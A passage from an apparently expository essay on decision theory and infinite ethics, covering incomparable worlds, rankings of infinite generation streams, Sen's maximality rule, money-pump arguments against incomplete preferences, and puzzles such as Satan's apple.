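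Anyone who keeps both conditions and transitivity must therefore treat Evens and Odds as incomparable. The case has the same structure as the choice between music and law, because making one more person happy improves Evens minus one without making it better than Odds. Critics of the argument about careers could say that one career was better and nobody had noticed, but an impartial ranking has no way to favour Evens or Odds, since they differ only in who is happy.

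Pareto dominance alone would leave far more gaps. It can't rank a world in which a million people are happy above one in which the only happy person is someone outside that million. Goodman and Lederman study a ranking that fills such gaps by subtracting each person's welfare in the second world from her welfare in the first and adding up the differences. The first world is at least as good as the second if the sum is the same number, zero or more, in every order of addition, or grows to infinity in every order.

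If infinitely many people each gain 1 and a billion people each lose 100, the sum of the differences grows to infinity in whatever order we add them, so the change is an improvement. Between Evens and Odds, the differences are infinitely many +1s and −1s. Their sum depends on the order, so the worlds are incomparable.

Goodman and Lederman prove that, for worlds with finitely many different levels of welfare, if this ranking leaves two worlds unranked, so does every ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, Permutation Invariance and one further axiom. Under that axiom, if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when we average each with the same third world, person by person. An egalitarian may reject the axiom because averaging can make a world more or less equal. Her ranking might therefore compare some pairs that this one leaves unranked, but it will still be incomplete, because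 Askell's proof does not use the axiom.

These gaps need not affect every decision in an infinite universe. If an act changes the welfare of finitely many people, the total change is finite, and the builder can compare the results by adding up gains and losses. But if every act might help infinitely many people and harm infinitely many others, she might be unable to rank any of her options.

### Endless generations

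Economists faced a similar problem much earlier when comparing policies that affect every future generation. The simplest solution is to give later generations less weight. If each generation counts half as much as the one before, and each generation's welfare has a limit, the total is finite even if the generations never end. But in 1928 the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that an impartial ranking should not depend on when people live.

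Economists often use a weak version of his idea called finite anonymity, under which swapping the places of finitely many generations leaves a stream as good as it was. They can't extend this to every rearrangement of infinitely many generations without contradicting Strong Pareto. For example, Evens and Evens minus one are rearrangements of each other, but Evens is better for person 2.

In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function satisfies both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Two levels of welfare, happy and unhappy, are enough to see why:

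1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1, and assign one to each generation. For every real number *x* between 0 and 1, let S(*x*) be the stream in which a generation is happy if its fraction is less than *x*.
2. Let S⁺(*x*) be the same stream with one more happy generation. By Strong Pareto it has a higher score, so there is an interval between the two scores, which belongs to *x*.
3. Take a larger number *z*. There are infinitely many fractions between *x* and *z*, so infinitely many generations are happy in S(*z*) but unhappy in S(*x*). By finite anonymity, we can exchange the extra happy generation in S⁺(*x*) for one of these without changing the score. Every generation that is now happy is also happy in S(*z*), along with infinitely many others, so S(*z*) has a higher score than S⁺(*x*).
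4. The interval belonging to *z* therefore lies entirely above the one belonging to *x*. The number line has no room for uncountably many separate intervals, which is also why no function represents a lexicographic ranking of pairs of real numbers.

As in that case, a complete ranking can exist without a real-valued function to represent it. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete, transitive ranking of infinite streams satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. This is consistent with Askell's result because finite anonymity allows only finitely many exchanges, while her proof exchanges infinitely many people at once.

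Svensson's result is of little practical use to a builder. William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that nobody can explicitly construct such a ranking by writing down a rule that compares every pair of streams. Mathematicians can prove that one exists only by using the axiom of choice, which lets them assume that certain objects exist without describing them.

She can write down incomplete rules, many of which depend on the order of the generations. One, known as "catching up", ranks a stream at least as high as another if, from some date onwards, its running total of welfare is never lower. Suppose happy generations (welfare 1) and unhappy ones (welfare 0) alternate in two streams, and only the first stream starts with a happy generation. The first stream's running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on, and the second's are 0, 1, 1, 2 and so on, so the rule ranks the first stream higher.

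The rule's result depends on counting generations from the earliest. Goodman and Lederman object that if infinitely many people live at the same time, as they might in an infinitely large universe, there is no natural order in which to count them. Permutation Invariance rules out "catching up" for this reason, and the two alternating streams are then incomparable, like Evens and Odds.

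## Choosing when no option is best

A planner who can't rank two policies for future generations still has to adopt one of them or do nothing, which is also a choice. If no option is best because some can't be compared, there are usually some that nothing else beats, and she can choose one of those. If no option is best because value goes on rising forever, she could have done better whatever she chose.

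### Taking any maximal option

Sen's rule for incomparable options is to choose any maximal one, meaning one that no other option beats. A finite menu always has a maximal option, as long as "better than" is transitive. If we start with any option and keep moving to a better one while there is one, transitivity makes each new option better than all the earlier ones. We therefore never return to an option, and on a finite menu we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. In *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) build this rule into a general model of choice and state that it always leaves an agent something to choose. This is true of finite menus, but it fails when the options are the whole numbers and larger is better, because there is always a larger number.

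Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, complain that orthodox decision theory has no advice for people with gaps in their rankings, because it counts them as irrational. Sen's rule does give them advice. A clarinettist choosing among a music contract, the same contract with ten dollars more, and a law contract should reject the plain music contract and may take either of the others. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that such cases need not threaten rational choice, and arguably do so only if the ranking is complete. If her ranking were complete, the same judgments would force her to call the law contract equal to both music contracts, although one music contract is better than the other.

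Following Sen's rule differs from picking one utility function from a multi-utility representation and maximising it. In the earlier example, option C scored 4 on both criteria and was maximal, even though no weighting of the two would select it.

The rule also allows responses to price changes that a complete ranking would rule out. Gorno and Rivello imagine Ann, who always wants more of two goods. When each costs a dollar a unit, she sometimes spends her dollar on the first and sometimes on the second. If her ranking is complete, she must be indifferent between a unit of each, so she will always buy the first once the price of the second rises by 50%. If she finds them incomparable, she may still buy the second, even though her dollar now buys only two-thirds of a unit.

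### Two permitted swaps

Suppose the clarinettist holds the music contract with the ten-dollar bonus, A+. Someone offers her the law contract, B, in exchange. B is not worse than A+, so she may accept. The same person then offers her the plain music contract, A, in exchange for B. A is not worse than B, so she may accept again. She ends up with A, when she could have kept A+ by doing nothing.

This could not happen if she used a single utility function throughout. She would swap A+ for B only if B scored at least as high as A+, and B for A only if A scored at least as high as B, but then A would score at least as high as A+.

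Unlike the stamp collector with cyclic preferences, who wanted every trade she made, the clarinettist has no preference for either of her trades, so nobody can count on exploiting her. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, admits that this is a poor scheme for a swindler, who may only end up exchanging a law contract for a music contract. But he thinks a better scheme can force the clarinettist to lose money.

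Gustafsson first considers the case where she knew about both offers in advance and accepted them anyway. He argues that the second swap wasn't the mistake, because A+ was no longer available and A was no worse than B. So the first swap was irrational. It would have been irrational even if she had then kept B, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what someone does later. He concludes that she should take a sure option rather than go on to a choice that might leave her with a slightly worse version of it and can't leave her with anything better.

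Now suppose she holds the plain music contract and knows she will get up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the game.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Music, minus $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Music, minus $2 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Law | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Law, minus $1 | She keeps music for free |

She works backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, law minus $1 and free music are incomparable, so she might choose either.
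2. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave her with law minus $1, which is worse than law, and can't get her anything better than law. By Gustafsson's principle, she accepts law.
3. At offer 2, she is in effect choosing between music minus $2 and law, so she might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with music minus $2 and can't get her anything better than music minus $1. She accepts, and pays a dollar for a contract she could have kept for free.

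### Remembering what was given up

The obvious advice is to refuse all four offers. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down, which makes this safe. If the clarinettist gives up A+ for law, she will then refuse A. In the four-offer game, once she has refused law she won't accept law minus $1, so refusing offer 3 is certain to leave her with free music. Once she has refused music minus $1, she won't accept music minus $2. She ends up with law or free music, and neither is worse than anything else she could have had.

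Thornley also shows that the policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she had turned down W, and the policy then ruled out X because it is worse than W, leaving her only Y, which is worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than W. Everything she could get by turning down W would then be worse than W, so if she had looked ahead, she would have taken W.

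Thornley replies to writers on AI safety who expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility because they think any other system would lose out by its own standards. He points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness. If the argument for Completeness fails, the other three arguments don't apply to someone with gaps in her ranking.

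Gustafsson considers a similar policy, on which a person sticks to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it, and objects that it makes the past matter when it shouldn't. Suppose two people hold identical law contracts, have the same preferences, and are offered the same plain music contract, but one turned down the bonus last week. Under Thornley's policy, she may not accept the offer but the other person may, even though neither can have the bonus now. Gustafsson calls the lost opportunity a sunk cost and thinks it isn't irrational to ignore it.

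That may be right, but it shows only that she could break her policy without being irrational, not that keeping it would be irrational. Her ranking gives her no reason to swap law for music, so she has to decide on some other basis, and a rule about the past is no worse than a coin toss. Someone who wants to act on an incomplete measure of value can adopt Thornley's policy and avoid the loss. Gustafsson's objection is stronger against anyone who claims that rationality *requires* her to follow such a policy.

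### Whether the policy fills the gaps

Another objection is that she has completed her ranking without admitting it. Once she has given up A+ for law, she refuses plain music, just as she would if she preferred law.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) considers this worry for his own rule, which is close to Thornley's. A person following the rule starts with the plans still open to her that her ranking permits, and picks any of them that was not worse than another such plan earlier on. Petersen proves that she never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He then distinguishes what her ranking permits from what she happens to do. If a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer the hay.

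A commenter on Petersen's essay objected that the clarinettist still completes her preferences, only at the start, when she picks her plan. But a choice among plans need not match any complete ranking. Suppose she finds A+ incomparable both with law and with law plus $5. Thornley's policy allows her to swap A+ for law, law for A+, A+ for law plus $5, and law plus $5 for A+, since she never takes anything worse than what she has given up. If she followed a complete ranking, she could make the first swap only if law were at least as good as A+, and the last only if A+ were at least as good as law plus $5. Law would then be at least as good as law plus $5, which is false.

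Petersen accepts that people's preferences can become more complete when they meet options they had never considered. But he proves that some options always remain incomparable, however many choices people face.

In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that people with incomplete rankings should want to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and trade it only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either topping.

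Suppose they start with mushroom 40% of the time and anchovy 60% of the time, and are offered one trade, which is anchovy if they have mushroom or pepperoni if they have anchovy. John vetoes the first trade and David the second, so nothing changes. They could instead agree to always accept anchovy for mushroom, and to accept pepperoni for anchovy at random with probability 2/3. They would still have anchovy 40% + 20% = 60% of the time, but they would have pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 40%, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

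This is a good argument against vetoing every trade that isn't an improvement, but a weaker one for complete rankings, because John and David could also compare whole plans for responding to offers and reject any plan that is worse for both of them than another. Petersen's rule does this and lets them choose freely among the remaining plans. If they complete their ranking by a random draw, the draw decides whether anchovy ranks above pepperoni, so the new ranking doesn't show which pizza is better.

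### One more happy day

Sen's rule doesn't help if God offers someone any finite number of happy days she names, because whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss several such problems and mention an older one, the philosopher John Pollock's EverBetter wine. The wine improves every day, and its owner will live forever. Whenever she thinks about opening it, she would do better to wait another day, but if she always waits, she never drinks it.

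She names a number of days only once, but she can reconsider the wine every morning, so a series of sensible delays can leave her with nothing. In another of their puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for every day he first spends in Hell. Each evening the man is owed more days in Heaven than before, and he accepts the same deal again, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues say his mistake is judging each deal without considering which later deals he will accept.

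Gustafsson gives the same kind of answer to the objection that money-pump arguments prove too much when offers are endless. In his example, someone can accept larger and larger sums and stop whenever she likes, but if she never stops, she has to return everything and pay a fee. Rationality can't require her to accept every offer, because if she foresaw that she would, she would refuse the first one. He suggests that she should walk away with what she had at the start, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary. But stopping after one trade, though arbitrary, would be just as safe and leave her richer.

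### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues describe a harder puzzle, in which looking ahead does not help. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within a few minutes. She may keep any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden.

Meacham (2010) assigns numbers to the case in *Binding and Its Consequences*. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, while expulsion lowers her total by 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the first adds 1/2 to her total, because one piece never changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing every piece would have left her with 0.

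Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this a discontinuity at infinity. As Eve takes more pieces, the value of her choices gets closer to 1, but the value of taking them all is far below 1. Bartha, Barker and Hájek note that she is open to a money pump even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues argue convincingly that she need not take them all, even though each piece improves any set without it. Someone choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe should wear her green trousers if they go better with everything than her other trousers do. A finite set of outfits has a best one, and it must include the green trousers, since otherwise she could improve it by changing into them. But Eve has no best set of pieces, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to her, and she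 can take just the first million.

She can't rely on that answer if she decides piece by piece. Even if she planned to stop at a million, the next piece will still be worth having when she gets there. If she thinks taking one piece would lead her to take all the rest, she has a reason to refuse it. But if she is sure her present choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece, which gets her expelled. Gustafsson's answer doesn't apply here, because his trader ends the game by refusing, while Eve gets the next offer either way.

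Eve would be safe if she could bind herself in advance to stop after a million pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore blame her loss on her inability to bind herself, not on any failure of rationality. The binding would have to be perfect, because even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently of the others, would make her certain to take infinitely many.

Meacham rejects the excuse that a theory isn't at fault if its bad results affect only people who can't bind themselves. He points out that binding has to involve an extra option, like a contract that settles all of Eve's later choices. Willpower would not be enough, because a strong-willed Eve who followed standard decision theory at every step would still take every piece. The contract would save her, but that doesn't show that the theory's advice is good when she has no contract.

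### Good enough, or always wrong

Standard decision theory permits an act only if no alternative has higher expected utility. Taken literally, this means that someone who can ask for any finite number of happy days will choose wrongly whatever number they pick, because a larger one was available. Some philosophers accept that such dilemmas exist. Their position is consistent, but it counts asking for a billion days as wrong, just like asking for none, even though no request would have been right. It is useful only if some choices can be more wrong than others.

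Arntzenius and colleagues prefer to rank the choices rather than ask which one is rational. They rank a request for two years of life above a request for one, a request for three above both, and so on. This ranking is correct and uses only comparisons the builder's measure already supplies, but it doesn't determine where to stop.

Satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, provides a stopping point. For menus without a maximum, Meacham suggests allowing any act that comes within a tiny margin of the upper limit on value or, if there is no limit, any act that reaches some very high score. If Eve can choose all her pieces at once and the margin is 0.001, ten pieces are enough, since they are worth 1 − 1/1,024.

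The rule works much better when value has a limit. Eve can lose at most 0.001 by stopping at ten pieces. Happy days have no limit, and a threshold of 1,000 units could mean 1,000 days or 1,000 hours, which is less than 42 days, because the unit of a cardinal scale is arbitrary. Someone who stops at 1,000 days also turns down another happy day that she could have without giving anything up. People usually satisfice because looking for something better takes time or money, and here it takes neither.

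### What to fall back on

A simple fallback is to keep what you have unless something better is available. This protects the clarinettist from losing her bonus, but like John and David's vetoes, it can also make her miss gains. If she has music without the bonus and could swap it for law, then swap law for music with the bonus, she will refuse the first swap and never get the bonus. The result also depends on which contract she happened to get first. When every option can be improved on, the rule gives no stopping point, because whatever number of happy days someone has chosen, a larger one is available.

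The clarinettist can safely toss a coin between two maximal options if she does it once and sticks to the result. If she tosses a new coin for each swap, she has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of losing her bonus. When she chooses a number of happy days, she can't give every whole number the same chance, because infinitely many equal chances add up to zero or infinity rather than 1. She could play the St Petersburg lottery for days instead of dollars. If each day is worth as much to her as the last, the lottery is better than any number she could name. But the same lottery with an extra day added to every prize is better still, so the lottery isn't a best option either.

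Thinking for longer is worthwhile if the gap in her ranking comes from ignorance. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that people lack a preference when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for what is at stake. More evidence could then close the gap, and someone who has to choose earlier could choose using only the beliefs she is confident enough about. Deliberation might also change what she cares about, as Wang thinks it can in a hard choice. But people may find it unpleasant to stay undecided, and *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* models this as a drawback of keeping one's options open. Delay would be much worse in Ashraf's case, because both attacks would go ahead if he deliberated for too long. More thought doesn't help the person choosing a number of happy days, because she already knows how every pair of numbers compares and would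 only think of larger numbers to name.

Asking someone else can help in the same way if the adviser knows more, but an adviser who also finds music and law incomparable can do no more than pick one. When the choice is a number of happy days, an adviser who wants the best for her also has no largest number to choose. An outsider could solve this problem by setting a limit, because there would then be a largest number allowed.

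Whether Eve is expelled can depend on whether she takes advice on each piece of apple separately or on all of them together. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that she has a separate adviser for each piece, all devoted to her interests and unable to communicate. Adviser 37 knows that his answer won't affect the others, so he tells her to take piece 37. The rest reason in the same way, so she takes every piece and is expelled. A single adviser with authority over all the pieces could tell her to take the first million and stop.
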